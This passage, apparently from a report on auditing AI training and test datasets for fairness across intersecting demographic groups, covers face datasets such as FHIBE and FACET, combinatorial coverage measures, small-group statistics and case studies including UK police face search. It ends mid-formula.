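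Xiang and colleagues tested existing programs on tasks such as finding faces and estimating body pose. They compared groups of at least ten people and kept only differences that were unlikely to be due to chance. They measured each gap as 1 minus the ratio of the worst group's median score to the best group's, so 0 means no gap. Groups defined by several attributes at once showed the largest gaps.

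Arithmetic explains part of that result. The median of a large group always lies between the medians of its parts, so dividing groups can widen the gap between the best and worst groups but can't narrow it, unless some parts become too small to include. A more useful result is that groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry showed much larger gaps than groups defined by only one of them. This suggests that skin tone is a poor stand-in for race, though researchers often use it as one.

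The group with the worst results also depended on the face detector. RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with light skin (type II on the Fitzpatrick scale). MTCNN did worst on men of European ancestry with type IV skin, and best on women of African ancestry with type II. (The dataset records pronouns, so "men" here means people who gave "he/him/his".) An auditor who checks only the group that did worst in another study may therefore miss the group that does worst with the program being audited.

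Records of pose and surroundings helped explain conflicting results from two datasets, which demographic labels alone could not have done. Programs that detect people did better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE, but better on lighter-skinned people in *FACET*, a benchmark of 32,000 images from Meta (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023). Xiang and colleagues found several other features associated with detection errors, including body pose, contact with another person and the number of visible body points, such as elbows and knees. When they limited the analysis of one detector to images with many visible body points, the differences between skin tones were no longer significant.

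### How finely to divide each attribute

Each extra category makes the check more precise but leaves fewer examples in each cell. *Gender Shades* grouped the six Fitzpatrick skin types into two. FACET uses the ten-tone Monk scale, which a sociologist developed with more attention to darker skin than the Fitzpatrick scale gives. FACET divides age more coarsely, into three bands, with everyone from 25 to 65 in the middle one. FHIBE records age in years and groups it into five bands afterwards.

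Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, tested how much the choice matters for training. They used records of Californians from 2018 US Census Bureau surveys to predict outcomes such as income or a long commute. One experiment changed only the labels for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. The first version put them all in one group, the second separated Asians from Pacific Islanders, and the third had more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian.

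The researchers judged every model on the most detailed labels, whichever labels it had learned from. For each of the ten or so groups, they calculated the true positive rate, which is roughly how well the model recognises people who have the outcome, and took the largest difference between any two groups.

Models that learned from the fine labels often didn't perform best, though one would expect them to. For journeys to work, the smallest difference, 0.03, came from a fairness method that used just two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn accidental features of a very small group, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being treated as one.

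A second experiment compared ways of grouping people who ticked "Other" as their race. Keeping them as a separate group often worked best for predicting employment, but no approach was consistently best for income. Moving each person into the racial group of the most similar individual did better with two of the methods. Background knowledge would have supported keeping a separate group, because 97% of those who ticked "Other" in the 2000 census also called themselves Hispanic.

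Both experiments varied the categories within race. Neither compared different sets of attributes, such as race and gender against race, gender and age, although Wang and colleagues say that similar tests could. They recommend choosing training labels by combining knowledge of the setting with experiments, but evaluating at the finest level possible, with error bars for small groups, and also reporting results for the larger groups.

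Dataset builders have reason to record fine categories even if nobody plans to train on them. They can merge Hmong and Cambodian into "Asian" later, but to split "Asian" they would have to ask the people in the dataset again.

### Combinations that cannot occur or do not matter

FHIBE's scheme allows 3,600 combinations of six pronoun categories, five age bands, twenty ancestry regions and six skin tones. Only 1,234 of them occur in the dataset, and an auditor has to decide how to interpret the absence of the other 2,366.

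Some empty combinations are impossible by definition. Someone labelled "no facial hair" can't also have a beard colour, and an adults-only dataset can't contain a 12-year-old. Statisticians call these structural zeros. The auditor should exclude them before counting, because collecting more data can't fill them and including them makes coverage look worse than it is.

Other combinations can occur but don't matter for the system. A program that checks faces at a passport gate doesn't need many images of people lying down. Leaving out such combinations is a judgement about how the system will be used, so the auditor should write down the reason and review it if somebody later installs the program elsewhere.

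Combinations should not be removed just because they are rare. FHIBE has at least ten men with light skin and African ancestry, a combination an auditor might mistake for a contradiction, and RetinaFace did worst on this group. A safe rule is to remove a combination only if the definitions of its labels contradict each other or the system will never be used on it. The rest should stay in the table, with a zero if the dataset has no examples.

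Recruiting rules leave some combinations of attributes with no participants. For FHIBE, Sony did not accept people who lived in mainland China, in countries under US sanctions or in four US states, including California and Texas, and everyone had to pass a short English test. These rules are one of the first things to check when a combination is missing from FHIBE.

### Where the labels come from

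Different attributes need different sources. Hutiri and Hoag list who or what supplied each of FHIBE's labels, and the main ones are these.

| Source | Attributes |
|---|---|
| The person in the picture | Age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone, body pose |
| The person who submitted it | Lighting, weather, scene, camera position |
| Hired annotators | Head pose, camera distance |
| Data stored by the camera | Camera model, exposure settings, time |

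A picture may not show a person's ancestry or pronouns, so the person is the best source. But people may lie, especially for money. Sony's suppliers paid more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave people a reason to send in somebody else's photographs. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images of 1,718 people. They then searched the web for 400 of the remaining people, found 14 of them, and concluded that about 3.5% of those left were probably suspect too. The people they removed were more often older and lighter-skinned, so the effort to fill small groups drew false entries into those groups in particular.

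Annotators can judge only what they see, so FACET, a dataset by Gustafson and colleagues at Meta, labels *perceived* skin tone, age group and gender presentation. Lighting changes how dark skin looks, and annotators' own skin tone can affect their judgement, so three annotators rated each person and each picked at least two neighbouring tones. The dataset keeps the number of votes for every tone instead of a single answer, and it records the lighting on the person. It leaves out race, partly because people can't reliably see it. This avoids wrong labels, but nobody can use FACET to check whether, for instance, Latino people are missing.

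Classifiers are the cheapest source of attribute labels and the most likely to mislead an audit of combined groups. Their overall accuracy can be high. In *Fairness is in the details* (2025), a paper on auditing face datasets, the FairFace classifier labelled gender correctly for 97.2% of celebrity photographs and 94.5% of computer-generated faces. It also labelled some faces in the background, adding people nobody meant to include.

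Small classification errors can inflate the count of a rare group because people from much larger groups are mislabelled as members. Suppose a classifier is right about gender 97% of the time and about skin tone 90% of the time, close to what FairFace achieves for gender and race on one set of real portraits. If the company runs it on its 1,000 portraits and the errors are independent, it will label about 70 people as darker-skinned women. These will include about 48 of the 490 lighter-skinned women, 13 of the 490 darker-skinned men and nine of the ten actual darker-skinned women. The audit will therefore show a count above a minimum of 50, though only nine of the 70 belong in the group.

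Wu and Bowyer had to rely on FairFace labels too. They gave all photographs of a person the race and gender that FairFace assigned most often across that person's photographs. For age, they compared FairFace with a second classifier, and the two gave different results for 70,000 images.

Label errors can also lead researchers to drop a category altogether. In their study of image generators, Wei and colleagues started with separate categories for Indian and Latino faces. FairFace did much worse on these two than on White, Black and Asian faces when they tested it on real portraits, so they merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into "Others". That label covers roughly four in ten of the world's people. As a result, the 24 groups they counted don't include separate groups for older Indian women or young Middle Eastern men. The same merger would have made it harder to see the shortage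 of Middle Eastern women in FairFace's own training images.

Wei and colleagues argue that the problem is judging race by appearance, whoever does it. They showed 300 generated faces to 19 people, who named the intended race correctly for 89% to 97% of the White, Black and Asian faces. The participants often confused Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and called Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern. However, the "correct" answer was the race the researchers had asked the generator to draw. The researchers noticed that some models drew Indian faces that looked Latino, so some of the confusion may come from the pictures. A second study found that the three groups overlap heavily in FairFace's internal representation of faces, but a different classifier might separate them.

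Merging categories into "Others" was probably better than publishing three unreliable figures, because generated faces have no ancestry to report and a classifier was the only source of labels. A dataset builder who can ask real people about their ancestry doesn't need "Others".

### Kong's objection to ever finer groups

The philosopher Youjin Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, objects to the usual definition of fairness for combined groups. Most computer scientists call an algorithm fair to these groups if some statistic, such as the share of loan applications it approves, is about equal for every combination of protected attributes.

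Kong mainly objects that this definition reduces intersectionality, which concerns how racism and sexism work together, to a way of sorting people. She traces the shortage of Black women in datasets to the people and companies that make them. Badly paid workers collect the images. They may picture a typical human as white or male, and they risk losing the work if they question instructions. The companies employ few Black women who might notice the shortage. Adding pictures of Black women to a dataset doesn't change these conditions.

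She also argues that the definition leads to a dilemma. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion groups, most of them with one member or none, and at that point the method compares individuals. Anyone who stops dividing earlier needs a reason for stopping there. Some researchers propose to protect only groups large enough for reliable statistics, but a group may be small in the data because of the discrimination at issue.

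Some groups have no category in the data. Kong cites the experience of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a non-binary scholar, at airport scanners that require the operator to press "male" or "female". Either choice can trigger an alarm. Without a non-binary category in the system, nobody can compare the false-alarm rate of non-binary travellers with that of other travellers.

Equal selection rates may not be fair. If a philosophy department admits a third of its 30 white male applicants and a third of its three Black female applicants, it takes ten white men and one Black woman, in a field that already has very few Black women.

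Kong is right that equal cells don't prove a system is fair, and that choosing attributes is partly a political decision that no statistical test can make. This dilemma is less serious for someone building a dataset than for someone demanding equal outcomes across every possible group. The builder needs a list they can justify, for example by the history of discrimination in the field, past complaints and known errors, and has to be willing to extend it when people point out who is missing. The list can still be wrong, but others can challenge the reasons for it. Wang and colleagues recommend starting from the same kind of knowledge, and give Crenshaw's choice of race and sex as an example.

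The objection is also not a reason to stop counting. Kong's explanation of why face programs fail on Black women begins with the small number of Black women in the data, and she says that researchers should keep categories and study them in relation to power.

### Too little data in each group

The other objection is statistical. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Even without age, that makes 2,592 groups, which is more than the number of people in FHIBE. An accuracy figure for a very small group means little, and for a group of one it can only be 0% or 100%.

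Some researchers relax the standard for small groups by multiplying each group's gap in accuracy by its share of the data. Himmelreich and colleagues show that if the largest permitted result is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data can never fail the test, even if the program gets every member wrong. The rule also rewards a company for collecting less data on the people it serves badly.

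They propose to ask whether the program is good enough for every group, instead of equally good for all, and to take account of uncertainty. If a program is right for a share m of the n people tested in a group, its true accuracy probably lies between

m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) and m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

If a model is 80% accurate on 1,000 people, the uncertainty range is 78% to 82%. With nine images, the median for FHIBE's combined groups, the range is 58% to 100%, and those nine images may show only two or three people.

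An auditor can then place the burden of proof on either side. The lenient test passes a program unless the upper end of some group's range falls below the required level. The strict test passes it only if the lower end is above that level for every group. If the requirement is 75%, a program with 80% accuracy on nine people passes the lenient test and fails the strict one. Himmelreich and colleagues admit that the lenient test could tempt a company not to collect more data on small groups. When they gave models more data from standard datasets, scores on both tests mostly rose, but a company whose program really is poor for a small group could still be tempted.

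The argument holds for error rates, and it limits Wang and colleagues' advice to evaluate at the finest level, because beyond some point error rates at that level can be estimated only within wide ranges. It doesn't apply to counts. Apart from labeling mistakes, an auditor can count the older Indian women in a dataset exactly, and needs that number to judge whether an error rate for them would be meaningful.

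## Counting how many combinations a dataset contains

An auditor who has settled on a list of attributes can count every cell. But the number of cells multiplies with each attribute, and a long table of small counts is hard to read or to compare with another dataset's. A common summary looks at only a few attributes at a time. The t-way coverage of a dataset is the number of different combinations of t attribute values that occur in it, divided by the number that could occur:

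t-way coverage = combinations of t values present ÷ combinations of t values possible

For t = 1 the combinations are single values, such as "60 or over". For t = 2 they are pairs, such as "60 or over, dim light", and when t equals the number of attributes they are whole cells. The second number excludes impossible combinations. The measure comes from software testing, where engineers use it to check how many combinations of settings their tests cover.

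### A worked example with five attributes

Suppose the company now records five attributes for each portrait and gives every value a digit.

| Attribute | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | lighter | medium | darker |
| Age band | under 30 | 30 to 59 | 60 or over |
| Lighting | bright | dim | |
| Head pose | facing the camera | turned | |
| Gender | man | woman | |

Five digits in this order describe a type of portrait. Type 21001, for example, is a darker-skinned woman aged 30 to 59, in bright light, facing the camera.

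There are 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 single values. To count the possible pairs of values, the auditor multiplies the numbers of values for each pair of attributes and adds the results. Skin tone and age give 9 pairs. Pairing either of them with one of the three two-valued attributes gives 6, and there are six ways to do this, which adds 36. Two two-valued attributes give 4, and there are three ways to choose them, which adds 12. The total is 57. The same method gives 54 + 72 + 8 = 134 triples, 108 + 48 = 156 combinations of four values and 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 cells. A shortcut is to expand (1 + 3x)²(1 + 2x)³, which has one bracket for each attribute. The coefficient of xᵗ is the number of combinations of t values.

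A single portrait contains ten of the 57 pairs, so a few well-chosen types go a long way. Three types, 00000, 11111 and 22000, are enough to contain all 12 values. These nine contain all 57 pairs:

00101, 01000, 02010, 10000, 11111, 12001, 20010, 21001, 22100

Fewer than nine types can't cover every pair, because skin tone and age alone form nine pairs and each portrait shows only one of them. For the same reason, covering every triple takes at least 18 types (three skin tones × three age bands × two genders, for instance). These 18 are enough: 00000, 00111, 01001, 01110, 02010, 02101, 10001, 10110, 11000, 11111, 12011, 12100, 20010, 20101, 21011, 21100, 22000 and 22111. The table shows how much each of the three sets covers.

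| Combinations of | Possible | Three types | Nine types | Eighteen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 12 | 12 (100%) | 12 (100%) | 12 (100%) |
| Two values | 57 | 27 (47%) | 57 (100%) | 57 (100%) |
| Three values | 134 | 29 (22%) | 83 (62%) | 134 (100%) |
| Four values | 156 | 15 (10%) | 45 (29%) | 90 (58%) |
| Five values (cells) | 72 | 3 (4%) | 9 (12.5%) | 18 (25%) |

If the company took 100 portraits of each of the nine types, every pair of values would occur at least 100 times, yet 63 of the 72 cells would be empty. The missing combinations would be ordinary ones. Each combination of skin tone and age would appear with only one gender. For example, all the darker-skinned women would be aged 30 to 59, and all the darker-skinned men would be either under 30 or at least 60. Every woman with her head turned would be in dim light.

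### Exact balance on every pair

Pairs can be perfectly balanced, not merely present, and still leave triples out. The smallest case has three attributes with two values each, and Khadka, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning*, use it to explain the idea. It consists of the types 000, 011, 101 and 110. Let the digits stand for skin tone (lighter, darker), gender (man, woman) and age (younger, older). A dataset with 250 portraits of each type contains:

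- lighter-skinned younger men
- lighter-skinned older women
- darker-skinned older men
- darker-skinned younger women

Each single-attribute total is 500, and each pair of attributes has 250 people in each of its four combinations. But four of the eight three-way combinations are missing, including darker-skinned older women. An auditor who checked every pair of attributes would still find no imbalance. Raking on pairs would not help either.

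Mathematicians call this arrangement an orthogonal array. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) defines one as a table in which every combination of t values appears exactly λ times, and a covering array as a looser version in which each appears at least once. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) studies covering arrays in which every combination must appear at least λ times. In a dataset, this λ is the minimum count τ applied to pairs or triples instead of cells. Repeating a covering array 50 times guarantees that each combination appears at least 50 times, as with the nine types above, but fills no additional cells.

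Choosing images this way also makes a dataset less representative of the population. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024), the testers picked images so that every combination of two, then three, then four recorded properties appeared. The selected images were spread almost evenly over the categories, and they resembled the original training data less as the rule became stricter.

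### What the percentage depends on

Coverage percentages depend heavily on how the auditor defines the attributes, so they can be misleading to compare across datasets. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) and other researchers treat attributes as given, while *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a paper on testing programs that answer questions about pictures, points out that the way testers split attributes determines what two-way coverage guarantees. Suppose the company merges skin tone and gender into one attribute with six values, such as "darker-skinned woman". The nine types now contain only 42 of the 58 possible pairs, so pair coverage drops from 100% to 72% even though the portraits are the same. Some of the new pairs, such as "darker-skinned woman, 60 or over", are triples under the old scheme. Merging attributes is therefore a simple way to require a few important triples without requiring all 134.

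Finer categories also lower coverage. FairFace contains 100% of its possible combinations of three attributes, while FHIBE, the Sony benchmark, contains only 34% of its possible combinations of four. FHIBE has fewer images and far finer categories, so its lower coverage does not make it the worse dataset.

An average can also hide the worst gap. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, a 2013 software-testing paper by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, distinguishes the total coverage used above from simple coverage, the share of attribute sets for which every combination of values occurs. In its example, four tests of four yes-or-no settings include 19 of the 24 pairs of values (79%), but only two of the six pairs of settings are complete (33%). The nine portrait types contain 62% of all triples, but none of the ten trios of attributes is complete. Coverage is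 75% for lighting, pose and gender but only 50% for skin tone, age and gender, which is probably the trio an auditor cares about most. Reporting coverage for each trio takes ten lines and shows these gaps.

### Why software testers stop at small combinations

Testers of ordinary software use small values of t because studies have found that faults usually involve only a few factors. *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (Kuhn, 2024) describes work at NIST, the US government's standards agency, on 15 years of medical-device recalls. A single factor caused 65% of the software faults, and one or two factors caused 96%. A two-factor fault might appear only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. In the other kinds of software that NIST has studied, no known failure needed more than six factors.

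A small set of tests can include every pair of values, and such a set should therefore find most faults. *Optimum Design of PIλDμ Controller for an Automatic Voltage Regulator System* gives an example with four settings of three values each, where nine tests cover every pair and testing every combination would take 81.

Engineers also use the measure to check tests they already have. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables. Engineers had written the tests by judgement, without considering combinations. According to NIST's figures, the tests covered 94% of pairs, 83% of triples, 67% of four-way combinations and 54% of five-way combinations. In large photograph collections that nobody planned around combinations, coverage probably also falls as the combinations include more attributes.

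It is less clear whether small combinations are enough for AI models. Khadka and colleagues found that models trained on tables of data, such as income and credit records, could often predict about as well from a few important features as from all of them, and sometimes better. That supports checking small combinations first, but those records have a dozen or so columns, and the result is weak evidence of which attributes interact in photographs of faces.

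### Comparing training data with test data

Plain coverage compares a dataset with everything that could occur. Often the more useful comparison is with the data the system will face. Set difference coverage is the share of the combinations in the test data that are absent from the training data:

set difference coverage = combinations in the test data but not in the training data ÷ combinations in the test data

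Despite the measure's name, a high value is bad. Zero means that the training data contains every combination in the test data, and 1 means that the two have none in common. The measure uses only combinations that occur in the data, so nobody has to work out which ones are possible.

If the company trains a program on the nine portrait types and tests it on the eighteen, the set difference coverage is 0 for pairs and 51/134, or 38%, for triples. The order of the datasets matters, because swapping them makes the coverage 0 for triples as well.

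Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed the measure and applied it to programs that decide whether a satellite image contains an aeroplane. Kuhn reports that one dataset had 21,151 images of Southern California and the other had 10,849 of Northern California, with 12 image features each divided into three ranges. A program trained on the southern images lost accuracy on the northern ones, but a program trained on the northern images kept its accuracy on the southern ones. The southern set lacked 12% of the pairs in the northern set, while the northern set lacked only 2% of the pairs in the southern set. The northern set therefore had about 11% more different pairs, from about half as many images.

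This fits the idea that variety matters more than size, but it is a single case, and the two regions could differ in ways the 12 features do not record. Kuhn says the link between these measures and accuracy needs much more work.

### The MNIST study

A more detailed test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 9,000 upright digits. They tested it on 1,000 other upright digits and on 10,000 digits at each of six rotations, from 15 to 90 degrees.

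The researchers described each image by four attributes. The first three were the digit, whether that digit has a closed loop (0, 6, 8 and 9 do), and how dark the image was, in four bands. These hardly change when an image is rotated, so the researchers added a fourth. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They reduced those numbers to two, plotted every image as a point on a square, and divided the square into 25 regions. The fourth attribute was the region containing the image's point. With four attributes, each image had six pairs of values.

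The table gives the results as percentages. The last two columns split the images at each angle into those whose six pairs all occurred in the training data and those with at least one pair that did not.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs absent from the rotated images | Rotated-image pairs absent from training | Accuracy, all pairs covered | Accuracy, some pair uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
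| 0° | 99 | 0 | 0 | | |
| 15° | 95 | 4 | 7 | 96 | 81 |
| 30° | 75 | 6 | 5 | 76 | 51 |
| 45° | 44 | 9 | 10 | 49 | 18 |
| 60° | 27 | 15 | 7 | 31 | 10 |
| 75° | 20 | 25 | 7 | 24 | 9 |
| 90° | 17 | 28 | 9 | 21 | 9 |

Set difference coverage as defined above, shown in the fourth column, did not predict the network's errors as one would expect. It stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The reverse measure, in the third column, rose steadily as accuracy fell, and Cody and colleagues base their claim of a correlation on it. This is weak evidence, because anything that grows with the angle would match the fall in accuracy equally well.

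The last two columns are more convincing because they compare images at the same angle. At 45 degrees the network recognised 49% of the covered images and 18% of the uncovered ones. Single attributes did not explain the gap. When the researchers instead counted an image as uncovered if its region contained any uncovered image, the gap shrank, and at 75 and 90 degrees it reversed. The exact combination predicted which images were hard much better than the region did. Still, an image with an unusual combination may be an odd-looking digit that would be hard to read whatever the training data contained.

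The results also show that full coverage does not guarantee accuracy. When the images were rotated 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 had only pairs that appeared in training, and the network misread 79% of those 6,848. The attributes barely captured the rotation that caused the errors. Early trials without the autoencoder regions found no link between coverage and error. An auditor of portraits runs the same risk with any attribute missing from the list, such as the camera.

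Cody and colleagues also tried to use coverage to choose training data. They compared a network trained on 9,000 digits at 15 degrees with one trained on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, and tested both on digits at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The second training set left 232 test images uncovered, compared with 1,337 for the first, and the second network's overall accuracy works out at about 85%, compared with 73% for the first. Most of that gain came on covered images, where accuracy rose from 75% to 85%. The second network was also trained on more images, including some at 30 degrees, an angle used in the test, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of coverage.

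Further training on uncovered images alone did not improve the original network on digits rotated 60 degrees or more. Adding 50 or 100 uncovered images to a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Sampling from the regions that contained uncovered images, without restricting the sample to those images, gave better results than random sampling.

The MNIST study presents its correlation as a refutation of Li and colleagues, who in 2019 reported no link between a test set's coverage and the number of its images that a network misclassified. Both findings could be correct, because Li and colleagues measured the coverage of units inside the network, while the MNIST study measured the coverage of attributes of the data.

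### Can gaps predict which examples a model gets wrong?

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, moved from images to six small public datasets on wine, rice, yeast, cars, breast cancer and a balance scale, with 178 to 3,810 records each. They trained three kinds of classifier on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, repeating this with ten random splits. They then separated the examples each classifier got right from those it got wrong, and calculated what share of the training data's combinations of two, three and four attributes was missing from each group. They took a large difference between the two groups as a sign that coverage can anticipate errors.

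They found a difference in every case except the yeast data with a decision tree classifier, where there was almost none. They then tried metric learning, which transforms the attributes so that examples of different classes lie further apart. With the best of three such methods, the difference grew in 10 of 18 combinations of dataset and t, stayed about the same in five, and shrank in all three for the rice dataset. They learned the transformations from all the data, including the correct answers for the test examples, so the gain on new data might be smaller.

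Group size may explain much of this difference, because a small group contains few combinations whatever its members are like. The wine test sets had about 36 records, and a classifier that is 85% accurate gets about five of them wrong. Five wines can contain at most 390 of the 1,950 possible pairs in that dataset, so they must lack most of the pairs in the training data, while the 31 correctly classified wines lack fewer. If group size is the cause, the difference should grow as classifiers become more accurate and the misclassified group shrinks, which Cody and Freeman report. It should vanish when the groups are equal, as they nearly were for the yeast decision tree, which was right 48% of the time. Comparing groups of the same size would have settled the matter. Without that test, the study adds little to the MNIST comparison of images at the same angle.

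### One image counts as much as a thousand

Coverage measures only whether a combination occurs. Suppose 992 of the company's 1,000 portraits show medium-skinned men under 30, facing the camera in bright light (type 10000), and the other eight include one of each remaining type from the list of nine. The dataset's pair coverage is 100%, the same as if each type had 111 portraits. FairFace likewise gets its perfect score even though its largest group is 135 times the size of its smallest, by Krug and Stober's count.

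One occurrence of a combination is enough in software testing, where the same input normally produces the same fault every time. Lanus, Lee and colleagues explain that it is not enough for AI models, which learn from repetition. A combination that appears once in the training data may have no effect on the model, and checking whether combinations occur does not measure how much more common some are than others. One occurrence is not enough in a test set either, because one portrait is too few to estimate an error rate.

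The simplest remedy is to count a combination as covered only if it occurs at least τ times. With τ = 50, the lopsided dataset covers ten of its 57 pairs, or 18%, because every pair outside the dominant type occurs at most eight times. The evenly spread version still scores 100%. An auditor can also list the count of each combination beside its equal share. The lopsided dataset has one darker-skinned person of 60 or over, but would have 111 if it were balanced on skin tone and age together. Neither step fixes a poor choice of t. The evenly spread dataset still lacks 51 triples and has, for example, no darker-skinned women over 60. Finding the groups that fall below a minimum, however many attributes define them, requires a different kind of search.

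Frequencies can also improve comparisons between two datasets. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, flag a combination x when

frequency of x in the first dataset > T × frequency of x in the second

where T is a threshold that the auditor chooses. Suppose turned heads in dim light make up 10% of the pictures that a product's users take, but 0.5% of its training data. Set difference coverage ignores this pair because it occurs in both datasets. With T = 10, the frequency test flags it, because it is 20 times as common in use as in training. The three researchers warn that when a dataset is small compared with the number of possible combinations, some differences will arise by chance. The danger grows with t, since the same images have to spread over more combinations.

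In a later draft, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) used differences in frequency to look for weaknesses in physical unclonable functions, circuits that identify a chip by tiny variations in its manufacture. They searched for combinations of input bits that had an unusually strong influence on the circuit's response. Checking only whether a combination was present or absent would have been much less informative, because common combinations occur with both responses.

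Builders can also use combination frequencies to select images. In a talk, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) describe CODEX, a tool that assembles a dataset of a given size in which combinations occur as close to equally often as possible. The balance it can achieve depends on the pool of images, because it cannot select combinations that the pool doesn't contain.

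## Whether thin coverage harms accuracy, and how many examples a group needs

A coverage count shows which combinations of attributes are rare or missing in a dataset, but not whether this does any harm. A program trained on very few darker-skinned women over 60 may make more mistakes on them, and an auditor with very few of them in the test data cannot reliably measure its error rate for that group. The evidence on whether thin training data reduces accuracy is mixed. The number of test examples needed can be calculated, and it is large.

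### A police face search

UK police forces use a program that compares a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The government published the full account of that test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), in December 2025.

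The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. In one part of the test, it searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, about 30,000 for each gender in each of three ethnic groups, so any match was false. The table gives the percentage of searches that produced a false match with the program's threshold set to 0.8. The standard error shows how much each figure would typically vary if the laboratory repeated the test with different volunteers.

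| Group | Volunteers | Searches with a false match (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 203 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Men | 198 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 111 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Asian | 98 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| White | 168 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| White women | 82 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| White men | 86 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

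As in *Gender Shades*, the average for Black people is not accurate for either Black women or Black men. Most false matches pair the person in the picture with someone of the same group, so the people at risk of wrongly appearing on a list of suspects are mainly Black women whose photographs the police already have.

The size of the gap depends on the threshold. At 0.9 the program made no false matches, but it missed about 8% of the people who were in the database. At 0.85 the false match rate for Black women was 1.2%, and the laboratory judged the differences between groups not statistically significant. The Home Office and police chiefs have refused to say which setting forces use. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. They reversed the decision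 a month later, when forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

The test does not show that thin training data caused the errors. The report contains nothing about the images that Cognitec, the program's maker, used for training. An imbalance in the database did not cause the errors, because it held equal numbers of each group. Black women were not simply harder to recognise either, since at the 0.9 threshold the program found 90.1% of the Black women in the database and 83.0% of the Black men. The program seems to give high similarity scores to pictures of Black women whether or not they show the same woman. It might do this because it had seen too few Black women to learn what distinguishes them, but other faults in its design could also be the cause.

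Other programs do better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the planned replacement on the same 401 people. Over a range of thresholds it made no errors on any group. At a much stricter setting it found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women, so a gap remained. Cognitec's own software has also improved. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* gives the false match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, as 1.9% for a 2018 version and 0.5% for a 2024 version. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the improvement came from better data.

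In November 2026 the police inspectorate still found that the algorithm was biased against ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* article.

### Adding Hispanic women to a training set

To find out how training data affects a model, researchers have to change the data and keep everything else the same. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) did this in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, using 6,889 criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected for its investigation of COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They trained a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of simple questions, to predict reoffending from sex, age band, race and marital status.

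Only 100 of the people were Hispanic women. The researchers set 20 aside at random as a test set, then trained the program five times, on everyone else's records plus those of 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining Hispanic women. With none, its accuracy on the test set was below 50%, worse than chance. Accuracy rose as they added records and levelled off at around 40 records. Overall accuracy was 76% every time. When they removed other small groups from the training data in the same way, accuracy was 39% for women of "other races" and 59% for men of "other races".

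This is direct evidence that leaving a group out can harm predictions for it, but much weaker evidence that 40 is the right number. In a test set of 20, each woman counts for five percentage points, and a result of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 28% to 72%. The levelling off could be due to the results for just one or two women. Repeating the experiment with many random choices of the 20 would have given a steadier curve.

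Overall accuracy was almost certain to stay at about 76% because Hispanic women were 1.5% of the records. Even a 27-point fall in their accuracy would lower the overall figure by only about 0.4 points.

Asudeh and colleagues see the result as support for a rule of thumb that each group needs about 30 examples. They also cite a survey handbook that recommends 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup. But their decision tree's task was unusually simple, because its four attributes allow only 224 combinations and it gives the same answer for everyone who shares one. A program that tells faces apart has to learn far more, so there is no reason to expect 40 photographs to be enough.

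### How error falls as a group grows

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, studied the relationship more generally. They propose that a program's error on a group g is roughly

error ≈ a / (n_g)^p + b / n^q + c

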